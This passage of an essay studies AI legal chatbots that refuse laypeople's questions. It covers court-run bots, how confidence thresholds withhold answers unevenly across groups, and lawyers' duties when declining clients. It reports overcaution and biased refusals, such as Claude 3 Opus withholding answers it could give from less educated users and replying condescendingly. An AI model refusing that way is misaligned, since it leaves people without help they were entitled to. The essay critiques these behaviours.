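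Individual errors can be serious. Owens and colleagues found invented or incorrect law in 13.1% of the Reddit posts, and one user nearly failed to serve papers on a defendant after relying on a court address the AI had made up. People may also trust an answer more than they admit. In the Stanford Law School interviews, average trust in the chatbot rose from 2.3 to 3.4 out of 6 after a short session. Some participants who said they didn't trust it still took specific facts for granted, such as the number of days an ordinance required.

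The best argument for refusing to answer the Florida tenant is that a wrong answer would stop the tenant from looking further. If the chatbot said the tenant had twenty days to respond, the usual period for answering a lawsuit in Florida, the tenant would miss the deadline, because the eviction statute allows only five. After a refusal, the tenant would at least know the question was still open and might find the right answer elsewhere.

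Whether refusals do less harm overall depends on what the same people would have done without an answer, and none of these studies measures that. The court records include only people who filed, and the Reddit posts come only from people who chose to write about using AI. Tang and colleagues asked what happened after a refusal, but not about legal problems. A study could settle the question by comparing people with similar legal problems who got an answer from a chatbot with those who got a refusal, and following both groups until their cases ended.

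### Chatbots run by courts

Courts could provide a fallback themselves. Alaska's courts have built a chatbot for probate, the process in which a court authorizes someone to distribute a dead person's property. According to the Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*, the chatbot answers only from the court's self-help pages and links to the ones it used. The court tells users to check the answers against those pages. It also keeps transcripts and may let outside organizations audit them.

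AVA won't give legal advice, tell people what to do, predict what will happen in a case or review a document, and it covers only one kind of case in one state. For other areas of law, the court sends people to its self-help pages. Like many commercial chatbots, then, even a court that wants to help people without lawyers gives information but not advice. AVA's limits depend mostly on the subject and type of request, so the court can tell people in advance what AVA won't answer.

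Even this narrow tool took far longer than planned. A consultant on the project told NBC News that it "was supposed to be a three-month project" but had taken more than a year and three months, according to Slashdot's *What Happened When Alaska's Court System Tried Answering Questions*. The court's administrative director said the answers needed to be 100% accurate. Runyon (2025), in *Chatbots for justice*, described AVA as in final testing in February 2025, but the court didn't release it until January 2026, according to Court Leader (2026), a podcast for court managers.

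By then the court had lowered its aims. Futurism's *Court System Says Hallucinating AI System Is Ready to Be Deployed* reports that it had first wanted AVA to match what the human staff of its self-help center could tell people. The team also removed AVA's condolences, because people who tried it were tired of hearing that everyone was sorry for their loss.

The team behind the Alaska Court System's chatbot, AVA, cut its list of test questions from 91 to 16, according to NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly* (2026). The shorter list is quicker to check by hand but gives much weaker evidence of accuracy. If the questions were typical of what users ask, answering all 91 correctly would put the upper confidence bound on the error rate at about 3%, while answering all 16 correctly would put it at about 17%. Neither result could establish that a chatbot is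 100% accurate. The court system was still offering AVA on its website in May 2026.

A broader service seems possible with enough work. Beagle+, a chatbot from the People's Law School in British Columbia, covers everyday legal problems. According to the Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice*, the chatbot was 70% accurate in trials with an early model, 90% with a better one, and 99% after its developers improved its search for information, filtered its responses and had people with legal knowledge review them. One error they had to fix was the common but false belief that private car sales are always final. Runyon advises courts and legal aid groups that want such a tool to set aside at least 30% of one employee's time for its content and 30% of another's for the technical side, which a small court may find hard to spare.

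Newer projects combine a chatbot with other kinds of help. *A Summer of Site Visits* (Frank, 2026) describes the Litigant Portal, which the nonprofit Free Law Project is building with courts in Ohio, Arizona and North Dakota. The portal guides people through particular legal situations and helps them prepare court forms. Users can click through the steps or ask an AI assistant that uses the same material from the court. If the assistant abstains, the user can go back to the steps and finish the form.

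## Which users are refused more often

The ten-question example did not identify the three people who got no answer. Some groups of users can be refused more often than others for two reasons. When a provider applies one confidence threshold to everyone, the system refuses a larger share of any group whose questions it is less confident about. A model can also respond to who is asking, and refuse one user a question that it would answer for another.

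### One threshold, unequal confidence

A system tends to be less confident about cases unlike those it learned from. In law, such unfamiliar cases might be questions about mobile home parks or questions in a language with little legal text online. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) reports that a single confidence threshold gave some languages lower coverage than others, and that translating the input reduced the gap.

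*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) uses margins to explain how a confidence threshold affects each group. An answer's margin is its confidence score if the answer is right, and the negative of that score if it is wrong. With a threshold of 1, the system answers correctly when the margin is 1 or more, answers incorrectly when it is −1 or less, and abstains when it is in between.

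Suppose the margins of three groups follow bell curves that each have a standard deviation of 1 but have different centers, and the threshold is 1. The table shows the results of these invented assumptions.

| Group | Accuracy if all answered | Share answered | Accuracy on answered questions | Share of correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large (70% of users) | 90% | 62% | 98% | 32% |
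| Small (20%) | 70% | 38% | 83% | 55% |
| Smallest (10%) | 40% | 33% | 32% | 74% |

The threshold raises overall accuracy from 81% to 92%, but the smallest group gets fewer answers, and a larger share of them are wrong. A provider who checked only overall accuracy would think the threshold was working well. The system makes more confident mistakes than confident correct answers for this group, so dropping the unsure cases lowers the group's accuracy. Jones and colleagues prove that the same happens with many other symmetric curves. With these curves, a stricter threshold steadily raises a group's accuracy if the system would get at least half of the group's cases right when answering them all, and steadily lowers it otherwise.

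They tested this on five datasets in which models tend to rely on a misleading clue. In chest X-rays, for example, doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a tube, so a model may rely on the tube and miss patients who have fluid but no tube, who may not have been treated yet. The study grouped examples by their correct label and whether the clue was present.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading clue | Accuracy of the worst group as abstention rises |
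|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair color in photos | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Water bird or land bird | Background | Rises and falls |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung | Support device | Rises and falls |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | Mention of Christianity | Rises and falls |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | Rises slowly |

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, cutting the share of examples the model answered from 100% to 50% raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%. The next-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between the two groups grew from 12 points to 20.

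The gaps mostly stopped widening when the model was about equally accurate for every group before it began to abstain. Jones and colleagues made accuracy roughly equal with a training method that focuses on whichever group has the highest error. Abstaining then improved accuracy at a similar rate for every group, although small gaps remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. The method needs a group label for each training example, which a chatbot provider may not have.

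### Fewer errors or more answers

A group with less accurate answers faces a dilemma, because reducing its errors may mean refusing its members more often. Jones and colleagues compare each system with a benchmark that gives the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but ignores groups when it chooses where to abstain. If the system gets most cases right in every group, the worst group can match its accuracy under that benchmark at every threshold only if:

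(borderline share in worst group ÷ borderline share in other groups) ≥ (error rate in worst group ÷ error rate in other groups)

A threshold first removes borderline cases, those with margins close to zero. If one group has an error rate of 30% and the others 10%, even a very low threshold must turn away that group's members at least three times as often as the others. That might suit people who can afford a lawyer, but it could easily do more harm than good to tenants who can't. Jones and colleagues leave the fairness of unequal coverage to future work.

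Setting the same error limit for every group also leads to unequal refusal rates. Salem and colleagues acknowledge that their separate thresholds control each group's error rate but not its coverage, and that a group with a higher error rate will get fewer answers. By Kotte's formula, a group with a 30% error rate would lose at least 22% of its answers under a 10% limit, while a group already at 10% need not lose any.

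Other kinds of inequality don't follow such a clear pattern. *FairlyUncertain* (2024) measured how evenly a system's favorable predictions were spread across groups. Abstaining made the spread more even on some data and less even on others, much as abstaining at random would. A provider can't tell from general research which groups its threshold will hurt.

An organization can't find out which users its system refuses more often by looking only at the questions the system answers. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, asked language models to infer the race of North Carolina voters from their names. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled only half of the voters, and 89.3% of those labels were correct. It refused outright for 21% of voters and answered "Unknown" for most of the others it didn't label. An older tool was just as accurate on the voters Haiku had labeled, and was 94.1% accurate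 on the half of voters where its own confidence was highest.

Haiku answered "Unknown" disproportionately often for older Black voters. Partly for this reason, its labels overstated the difference in average age between white and Black voters by 6.0 years (the true difference was 4.3). These voters were the subject of the questions, not the users asking them, but a provider that studied only answered questions could get a similarly distorted picture of its users.

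### Users who describe their case badly

People without legal training may get less reliable answers because of how they describe their problem. In the *LexPilot* experiment by Zhang and colleagues, non-law students wrote nearly as much as law students but included fewer of the decisive facts. Lou and Shin cite a similar experiment with a mock online court, in which laypeople reported relevant details less effectively than lawyers who had the same facts. Lou and Shin worry that better models will mostly help people who already know what to tell a model, and so widen the gap between people with and without lawyers.

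It is less clear that poor descriptions lead to more refusals. In research that Lou and Shin cite, models assumed a value for a missing fact without saying so 41.1% of the time. Other research they cite found that leading models grew more confident as they received more context, even when that context was still not enough to answer the question. The Florida tenant who leaves out the state may therefore be more likely to get a confident wrong answer than a refusal.

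### Models that react to the user

The best-known evidence that a model may refuse some users more often than others is now old. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave three models multiple-choice questions, 817 about common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams. They put a short biography of an imaginary user before each question, varying the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin. The table shows how often each model refused to answer.

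| Model | No biography | Less educated, non-native speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.61% | Almost 11% |
| GPT-4 | 0.19% | 0.03% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.95% | 1.83% |

Only Claude refused these users more often. It answered the same questions correctly for other users, so it was withholding answers it could give. In one reply, it said a question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". The researchers judged 43.74% of its refusals to less educated users to be condescending, patronizing or mocking. Claude also refused to discuss some topics, including nuclear power and women's health, with less educated users from Iran or Russia.

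Refusal rates alone don't show how well a model works for these users. GPT-4 and Llama 3 didn't refuse them more often, but all three models were significantly less accurate on the questions about misconceptions when the biography described someone with less education.

The biographies were artificial, and the researchers admit that those written by a language model may have exaggerated the effect. But a chatbot with memory of earlier conversations may have similar information about its users even when they don't repeat it.

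Later studies suggest that the effect depends heavily on the model and the task. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 open models by asking them to adopt 15 identities, such as a Black person or a Muslim. The models refused 14.7% of requests to rate how offensive a text was, but only 1.4% of requests to judge whether one sentence followed from another. Refusals almost disappeared in newer Llama and Qwen models but increased in Gemma 2. This is indirect evidence about users, because the prompts assigned the identities to the model rather than to the user.

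In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), two models answered every request for career advice, whichever of eight identities the user had. But there were only 30 prompts for each identity. If those prompts were a random sample, the upper confidence bound on each group's refusal rate would still be about 10%.

Differences persist in some newer models. *Hearsay* (2026) asked versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini to diagnose a medical image without attaching one, so the right response was to decline. In six of nine combinations of model and image type, the refusal rate depended on the demographic description in the prompt. A lower refusal rate was worse in this test, because a model that didn't decline invented a diagnosis.

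### Stated identity and dialect

People rarely state their race when they ask a question, but their writing may suggest it. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared these two signals. They asked two small open models to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts began with a statement such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". Others gave no biography but phrased the instruction in African American Vernacular English, Singaporean English or standard English.

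Qwen 3 never refused. For Gemma 3, changing "White" to "Black" in the biography raised the probability of a refusal by 7.5 percentage points, while changing it to "Singaporean" lowered it by 1.8. Haq and Saldías call almost 98% of the refusals soft, such as asking for the full prompt when the user had already given it. The user may only need to send one more message after a soft refusal, so it is less serious than a chatbot telling a tenant to find a lawyer.

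Haq and Saldías conclude that writing in dialect almost eliminates the refusals that stating an identity causes. The number of soft refusals gives a more complicated picture:

| Prompt | Soft refusals | Approximate share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| States that the user is Black | 630 | 28% |
| States that the user is white or Singaporean (two sets of prompts) | 848 | 19% |
| African American Vernacular English, no biography | 116 | 5% |
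| Standard English, no biography | 95 | 4% |
| Singaporean English, no biography | 16 | 1% |

Users who said they were white or Singaporean also got far more soft refusals than users who said nothing about themselves, so having any biography at all accounted for much of the effect. Dialect led to far fewer refusals than a stated identity did. But only Singaporean English reduced refusals compared with standard English and no biography, and African American Vernacular English slightly increased them. The study used only one sentence per dialect, so a different sentence might have given a different result.

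Models also sometimes answered but left out details. When asked about a former congressman, they mostly mentioned only vague "legal trouble" to users who said they were Black or Singaporean, but told users who wrote in dialect about a conviction and a prison term. Being more forthcoming doesn't make a model more accurate, however. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) found that models did worse on questions written in nonstandard English.

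### Requests that mention a group

A model may also refuse because of the group a request is about, regardless of who is asking. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) inserted the names of 41 groups into 800 harmful requests, such as one for an essay arguing that a group should not hold important jobs. Averaged across three models, refusals were most common when the target was Mexican, transgender or Jewish people, and least common for groups such as Americans, men and Taoists.

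Khorramrouz and Levy tested only harmful requests, all of which the models should have refused, so a higher refusal rate means better protection for the group. The study does not show which users get fewer answers, but it suggests a risk for people who need help with discrimination. A tenant, for example, might have to repeat a landlord's insult to explain the problem, and the study did not test whether models would refuse such a request.

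### Tests on legal questions

Most of these studies used questions that had little to do with law. Two others asked for legal information, but they required the models to answer yes or no, so neither could measure refusals.

In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) gave Llama 3 and Qwen3 real conversations with 1,396 people, each followed by a question from one of five fields, including law. The models' answers varied with the person's ethnicity and gender, although the correct answer was the same for everyone. The researchers chose the legal questions on which each model was most uncertain, so the effect on typical questions is probably smaller. But if a provider had its model abstain below a confidence threshold, uncertain questions would be the closest to that threshold, and even a small shift in confidence could determine whether a user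 got an answer.

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested a more recent model, GPT-5.2, and two small open models. In one of the legal questions, a worker in New Hampshire asks whether it is illegal not to pay overtime. The researchers signaled the user's race through a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit statement.

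Llama 3.1 was less likely to give a favorable legal answer to Black users than to white users, and the size of the gap depended on how the user's race was signaled. GPT-5.2 favored Black users with some signals and white users with others. Across health, salary and legal questions, a test that used only one signal would have gotten the direction of the racial difference wrong about a third of the time. This is a reason for caution about the studies by Haq and Saldías and by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, which used only a few ways of describing each user.

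The models may have responded to the wording more than to race. OLMo 2 never predicted that a user writing in African American Vernacular English was Black, yet its answers changed more with dialect than the other models' answers did. The measured effects on GPT-5.2's legal answers were tiny. Making a prompt one school grade harder to read changed the probability of a "yes" by 0.2 percentage points.

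The closest evidence on refusals in law comes from Kucherenko and colleagues, who found that stating a legal role could make small open models refuse more often. But their prompts presented the user as a lawyer or member of court staff, not as someone looking for help.

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) offers a design that could fill this gap. It used language models to rewrite real consumer complaints in 36 styles, varying the writer's apparent age, location, education and social class while keeping every fact. A similar study could rewrite tenants' questions, let the chatbots reply freely, and count the refusals. It should also check the answers, since a group with few refusals may be getting more wrong answers.

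### When unequal abstention may be unlawful

*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) argues that using a confidence threshold can amount to unlawful discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010. The paper considers AI systems that advise lenders on loans and judges on sentences. When a prediction is too uncertain, the system withholds it and the human decides alone. Because these systems defer to a human, the argument needs some changes before it can apply to a chatbot that refuses to answer a tenant.

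The Act covers services to the public and protects characteristics such as race, sex, age, disability and religion. It does not protect people for being poor or lacking a lawyer, so those who lose most from a refusal may have no claim unless they also belong to a protected group. (The Florida tenant would need to rely on American law.)

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favorably because of a protected characteristic, and the law allows almost no justification for it. Sargeant and colleagues think an uncertainty threshold is unlikely to count as direct discrimination, because uncertainty depends on many things, such as the quality and amount of data, and doesn't match race or sex closely enough.

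That seems right for a threshold, but a model that reacts to who the user is is a different matter. If changing "White" to "Black" in an otherwise identical request makes a refusal more likely, the difference in treatment seems to depend on race itself. The user might then have a claim of direct discrimination, and the provider couldn't defend its refusals by saying they were meant to prevent errors.

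Sargeant and colleagues see indirect discrimination as the more likely claim against a threshold. It has three steps:

1. **There is a rule that applies to everyone.** A confidence threshold clearly qualifies.
2. **The rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage.** For loans, Sargeant and colleagues point to slower and less consistent human review. A chatbot user who is refused gets no review at all, which seems worse, but a user who would have received a wrong answer may be better off. The share of correct answers withheld from each group would therefore be stronger evidence than the refusal rate alone. A claimant would also need figures for the particular system, since the effects of abstention vary so much.
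3. **The provider cannot justify the rule.** To do so, it must show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, and a court would consider whether a less discriminatory alternative was available.

The third step may be difficult for a provider whose users have no other source of help. Refusing reduces the chatbot's errors but may not reduce its users' errors. In the earlier example, refusing to give an answer that was 80% likely to be right would double the risk of a serious mistake for a tenant acting alone.

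Sargeant and colleagues suggest that it is legally safer to show an uncertain prediction with a warning than to withhold it, but they admit that this may not lead to better decisions. Research they cite found that when lenders overrode a model, most did no better than chance or favored people who were already advantaged. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be to answer a tenant's question and state clearly how uncertain the answer is. But Sargeant and colleagues assume that the reader has been trained to interpret the warning, and a tenant would not have been.

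Another alternative is to set a separate threshold for each group. If the groups were defined by race, this could itself be direct discrimination, since the provider would be treating people differently because of their race.

British public bodies have a further duty to consider how their decisions affect equality. In a 2020 case about facial recognition, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased. The ruling did not require proof that it was. A public body that offered a legal chatbot would probably need to check for unequal refusals before launch and keep checking afterwards. Private providers have no equivalent duty to investigate, so a user who suspected discrimination would have to prove it, probably without access to the provider's records of whom it had refused.

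## What a lawyer who declines a client still owes

Discrimination law limits whom a provider may refuse, but the law governing lawyers gives more guidance on how to refuse. An American lawyer may usually turn away a prospective client, but can be liable if the person leaves with a false idea of their legal situation. Lawyers have spent decades working out what a careful refusal should contain, and a chatbot's refusal can be judged by their standard.

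### A lawyer who saw no case

The classic decision is the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Togstad v. Vesely, Otto, Miller & Keefe* (1980). In August 1971, doctors placed a clamp on an artery in John Togstad's neck to treat an aneurysm, a weak, bulging spot in an artery wall. Two days later a nurse found that he couldn't speak or move. He never regained his speech, and his right arm and leg remained severely paralyzed.

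About fourteen months later, his wife, Joan Togstad, met a lawyer named Jerre Miller. She described what had happened at the hospital, including that a nurse said she discovered Mr. Togstad's condition only because she entered his room by mistake. Miller asked questions and took notes for 45 minutes to an hour. He didn't charge for the meeting or ask for permission to see the medical records.

Mrs. Togstad and Miller remembered the end of the meeting differently. She remembered him saying that he didn't think the family had a case but would discuss it with his partner. She expected him to call if he changed his mind, and concluded there was no case when he didn't. Miller remembered saying only that she had no case his firm would be interested in taking. He also remembered telling her that the firm had no expertise in medical malpractice and that she should get another opinion promptly if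 she wanted one.

In both accounts, Miller did not mention that Minnesota gave patients two years to sue. Counted from the day of the injury, that period had nearly eleven months left when they met. Mrs. Togstad waited a year before she saw another lawyer.

The Togstads sued Miller and his firm. They had to prove that a free meeting of under an hour had created a lawyer-client relationship, that Miller was negligent, that his negligence caused their loss, and that they would otherwise have won their case against the surgeon. The jury agreed on every point and awarded $610,500 to Mr. Togstad and $39,000 to Mrs. Togstad. The Supreme Court upheld both awards and refused to deduct the fee Miller would have earned by taking the case. In 1981, the same court ruled that the lawyer could not recover any of the money from the surgeon, whom the jury had blamed for the injury.

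On appeal, the court had to assume that Mrs. Togstad's testimony was true and ask whether a jury could reasonably have reached this verdict, so it never decided whose memory was right. The difference between the two accounts still matters because the expert witnesses distinguished between declining a case and giving an opinion on it. One of Miller's own experts testified that a lawyer who declines a case need only tell the person so, but that a lawyer who is asked whether the claim is any good must check the hospital records and consult a specialist before answering. Another defense expert agreed that a lawyer who gave such an opinion fourteen months after the injury should mention the two-year limit.

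The court's reasoning in *Togstad* begins with the advice that Mrs. Togstad asked for and received, so the case is narrower than its reputation. Aaron Hall, a Minnesota lawyer, for example, summarizes it as holding a firm liable for failing to notify someone its lawyer had met. On the evidence in the case, a lawyer who had said only "we can't take this" might have owed her nothing more. The lawyer most at risk is one who offers a quick opinion without mentioning the deadline.

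### The rules on turning people away

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, and states adopt them with their own changes. A lawyer who breaks the adopted rules can face discipline. Four of the Model Rules are relevant when a lawyer declines a client.

| Model Rule | Whom it protects | What the lawyer owes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1, competence | Clients, and prospective clients who get help on the merits | The knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that the work reasonably needs |
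| 1.18, prospective clients | People who consult a lawyer about hiring them | Confidentiality, and limits on acting for the other side |
| 1.2(c), limited-scope work | Clients who agree to partial help | A limit that is reasonable and that the client understands and accepts |
| 1.16, declining or ending work | Mainly existing clients | On ending the work, reasonable notice, time to find another lawyer, and the return of papers and unearned fees |

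None of the four expressly tells lawyers to warn people they turn away about deadlines. Rule 1.18 comes closest, but it deals mainly with secrets and conflicts of interest. The ABA adopted it only in 2002, according to the Washington State Bar News' *RPC 1.18* (2025). According to a comment in the Minnesota Legislature's *Rule 1.18 Duties to Prospective Client* (2005), prospective clients should get some but not all of the protection that clients get. Another comment refers lawyers who help with the merits to the duty of competence. The *Togstad* experts drew the same distinction.

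The rule on limited-scope work allows a lawyer to give a small amount of help. A comment that the Minnesota Legislature publishes with Rule 1.2 describes a client who wants general information about a common and typically uncomplicated legal problem. The lawyer can agree to provide only a brief phone call, but that limit would be unreasonable if the call were too short to produce advice the client could rely on. OTLA Trial Lawyer (2023), an Oregon lawyers' magazine, warns that a client's agreement to a limit doesn't prove that the lawyer met the standard of care. By this measure, a chatbot could reasonably tell the Florida tenant the deadline and decline the rest, as long as the deadline was right.

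A lawyer's obligations grow once the work has begun. The Minnesota Legislature's *Rule 1.16 Declining or Terminating Representation* advises lawyers not to accept a case unless they can handle it competently, promptly and to completion. A lawyer who leaves partway must take reasonable steps to protect the client. Moses (2025) explains in *ABA Formal Opinion 516 Provides Clarity Regarding Permissive Withdrawal From Attorney-Client Relationship* that the model rule lets a lawyer withdraw if doing so won't materially harm the client's interests. California omits that ground and requires a lawyer who withdraws for any reason to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable prejudice to the client.

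The same reasoning applies to when a chatbot refuses. The tenant loses a minute if the chatbot declines the first message, but has no time left to find anyone else if it helps draft a motion for four days and declines to finish it on the fifth.

Lawyers commonly protect themselves with a non-engagement letter, which some in Minnesota call a "Togstad letter". In it, the firm tells the person that it is not acting for them, that deadlines may be running, and that they should seek other advice soon. Hall's reason for sending one is that the person might later blame the lawyer for a missed deadline, and a written notice "forecloses that argument". The deadline warning is of limited use to someone who can't tell whether they have five days or two years, and a mailed letter could reach the Florida tenant after the deadline had passed. Naming the date would help much more, but a lawyer who names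 the wrong one has given negligent advice.

A lawyer who says nothing can also be sued. In a New Mexico case published by NMOneSource, a woman sued lawyers who had let the time limit on her claim expire. She argued that they should have told her if they weren't willing to represent her. The trial court ended her suit because she had no contract with them. The appeals court reversed that ruling, which let her suit continue but did not establish that she was right.

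### Free advice in California

Under Minnesota's Rule 1.18, a person who consults a lawyer about possibly hiring that lawyer is a prospective client. Under California's version, a person who asks for a lawyer's professional advice with no thought of hiring the lawyer can be one too.

California also seems to expect more of a lawyer who declines a case. According to the Contra Costa County Bar Association's *Rule 1.18*, even before the state adopted the rule, the duty of competence required lawyers to advise prospective clients about time limits and other issues that a reasonable lawyer should know could affect them. A lawyer who didn't could face discipline or a malpractice claim. As the association describes it, this duty applies whether or not the lawyer offered an opinion on the case. Miller's account of the meeting might not have protected him in California, because even by that account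 he didn't mention the two-year limit.

Neither state exempts free advice. The Minnesota Supreme Court found enough evidence of a lawyer-client relationship even though Mrs. Togstad paid nothing, and it noted that under a negligence approach the person need not have asked for the advice. The states differ more over a lawyer who gives no advice. A chatbot that refuses to answer is much like that lawyer.

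### From the law office to the chat window

A court would probably not find a lawyer-client relationship between the tenant and a chatbot, because no lawyer is involved. But the negligence test in *Togstad* depends on whether an attorney gave legal advice when they could reasonably foresee that careless advice would injure the person receiving it. If it weren't limited to attorneys, this test would be close to an ordinary test for a duty of care. A chatbot's answer about an eviction might then meet it, but a bare refusal would not, because it contains no advice.

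Many refusals contain more than that. If the chatbot tells the tenant that a wrong amount is usually a minor error and then recommends a lawyer, the tenant has heard an opinion on the merits with no mention of the deadline, much as Mrs. Togstad said she had. A false reason for abstaining could do similar harm. Ling and colleagues found that models sometimes label an answerable question unanswerable. A tenant who is told this about the defense might take it as a judgment against the defense and give up.

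Reliance is harder to show. Mrs. Togstad met with a licensed lawyer in a law office and left believing she had received a "qualified, quality legal opinion". A chatbot user has probably seen a disclaimer, and few people would take "consult a lawyer" to mean that there's no hurry. The standard Florida eviction summons also gives the five-day deadline, while Mrs. Togstad had no document to warn her. Reliance becomes more reasonable the more heavily a provider promotes its system's legal ability, but relying on a refusal is still harder to defend than relying on an answer.

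Miller also had most of the facts he needed to give a warning, since he knew that the injury had happened in Minnesota more than a year earlier. The chatbot hasn't been told which state the tenant lives in or when the summons arrived, so it can't work out a deadline. But unlike a book, it can ask, and developers can train models to do so, which makes the missing facts a poor excuse.

A tenant who overcame these difficulties would still have to prove that a proper warning would have changed the outcome. The Togstads had lost a claim worth more than $600,000, whereas the Florida tenant would have lost a defense that might only delay the case. Even if a court accepted the whole analogy, the tenant might recover little and so bear most of the cost of the refusal.

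A lawyer who turns the tenant away must also still keep their conversation confidential. A chatbot provider generally has no such professional duty, and a court could order it to hand over the chat. A tenant who tells a chatbot that they are three months behind on the rent, and is then refused an answer, may have created evidence for the landlord without getting any help.

### Whether a provider owes anything when its system is silent

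American negligence law does not generally require anyone to help a stranger. The publisher of a renting handbook owes nothing to a reader whose problem the book leaves out, and a search company hasn't wronged someone whose search returns no results. On this view, a chatbot that declines to answer leaves the tenant no worse off. A duty to speak would also be hard to define. The provider would have to decide which of millions of conversations involve a deadline, often without knowing which country the user is in. It might avoid the problem by blocking legal questions altogether, which would make the tenant even less likely to learn about the five days.

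The opposing argument starts from an exception, which is that someone who begins to help must do so with reasonable care, especially if the other person stops looking for help as a result. The duty can extend to people who never hired the professional. In 1995, Britain's highest court held by three to two that a solicitor was liable to two daughters who lost an inheritance because he was slow to prepare their father's new will. But he had agreed to do the work for their father, so the case doesn't support a claim by someone whose request a professional turned down at once.

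A comment to Rule 1.18 fits a chatbot better. According to the Minnesota Legislature, a consultation has probably taken place if a lawyer's advertising specifically invites people to send information about a possible case, without clear warnings that limit the lawyer's obligations, and someone sends it. A chat window also invites information. The system may ask follow-up questions, and the tenant uses part of a five-day deadline to answer them. The argument is that by inviting the question, the provider has undertaken to handle it with some care, even if the system declines to answer.

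The comparison is limited because the comment concerns people who hope to hire a lawyer, and it mainly gives them confidentiality. Under the same comment, someone who responds to advertising that merely gives general legal information has not consulted a lawyer. A general-purpose chatbot invites questions on every subject, and a clear warning would weaken the argument further.

The undertaking argument is fairly convincing for a service that advertises help with evictions, collects the tenant's story and then declines, but weak for a general chatbot that declines the first message. A general chatbot that has discussed the notice for an hour falls in between. I would put it closer to the eviction service, because the tenant has had good reason to stop looking elsewhere.

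The duty could be small, requiring a warning about the deadline but not an opinion on the defense. *Togstad* gives lawyers an incentive to say less, but if the duty came from the invitation, a provider couldn't avoid it by limiting its system's answers. The provider could avoid it by telling users before they type anything that the system won't handle eviction cases, which would at least save the tenant time.

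The legal profession has so far paid more attention to who may give legal advice than to the people who are refused it. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) address public-facing AI systems together with the unauthorized practice of law, but none of the 20 guidelines is devoted to the people these systems turn away.

### What legal experts wanted a chatbot to say

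For *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…* (2024), Cheong, Xia and colleagues asked 20 legal experts in August 2023 how a general-purpose chatbot should respond to legal questions. Twelve practicing lawyers, four law professors, three law students and a researcher met in seven online workshops. The team drew 33 realistic questions from a Reddit advice forum and from legal practice, on matters such as housing, employment, divorce and criminal charges. Each workshop used 20 of these questions, and participants picked a few and chose suitable responses from seven types. The team later scored the types from 0 to 6.

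| Score | Type of response | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Content warning | Warns that the question may violate its content policy |
| 1 | Refuse | Recommends a professional |
| 2 | Empathize and refuse | Expresses sympathy, then declines |
| 3 | Give information | Lists relevant laws without applying them |
| 4 | Help with the question | Explains the issues and asks for missing facts |
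| 5 | Help with possible outcomes | Discusses how the matter might turn out |
| 6 | Recommend actions | Applies the law and suggests next steps |

None of the experts chose the content warning, and few chose recommending actions. Most choices fell between the two, and the researchers conclude that the experts generally preferred information without a definite judgment.

The individual scores suggest that outright refusal had little support. The researchers scored each expert by averaging the most generous response the expert chose for each question. The mean across the 20 experts is 4.0, and 15 of them averaged 4 or more. Only three averaged below 3, the score for giving information. These scores are skewed toward generosity because they ignore any more cautious response an expert chose for the same question. They are also based on just 42 judgments, about questions the experts picked themselves.

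Cheong and colleagues also report that experts who used AI more in general were more open to detailed responses. That finding is shaky because using AI at work was associated with less openness, and the statistical model as a whole did not meet the usual standard for significance.

The experts drew the line between information and opinion roughly where licensing rules do. They thought a chatbot could say that drunk driving is illegal in Washington State, but not whether a man who fell asleep in a parked car after drinking had broken that law. Several also objected to a chatbot recommending a course of action, predicting who would win, or weighing the pros and cons of a choice.

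Many of the experts wanted the chatbot to ask questions, as a lawyer does in a first interview. One was nervous about giving advice based on an incomplete story because "so many facts are missing". Others pointed out that a recommendation is of little use if the person lacks the money, time or transport to follow it, which is also a fair criticism of telling a poor tenant to hire a lawyer. But one expert warned that narrowing down the facts and applying rules to them would "make the AI become your lawyer", despite having the highest possible score for openness to detailed responses.

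The study has limits. The experts had used the chatbots of 2023, 18 of the 20 worked in the United States, and lawyers have a professional interest in reserving opinions for lawyers. The researchers didn't ask the people who need legal help. OpenAI funded the work through a grant program.

In later studies, a lawyer in the study by Escher and colleagues and some of the users Tang and colleagues interviewed wanted the chatbot to ask questions before it responded. But people with legal problems often want more help than the experts in the 2023 workshops thought proper. Most of the Reddit posters Owens and colleagues studied had used AI to draft something, which goes well beyond getting information.

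### Rewriting the tenant's refusal

The Florida tenant's chatbot replied that it couldn't give legal advice and that the tenant should consult a lawyer. A reply that met the lawyer's standard would need two messages, because the tenant hadn't given the state or the date of the summons. The first could read:

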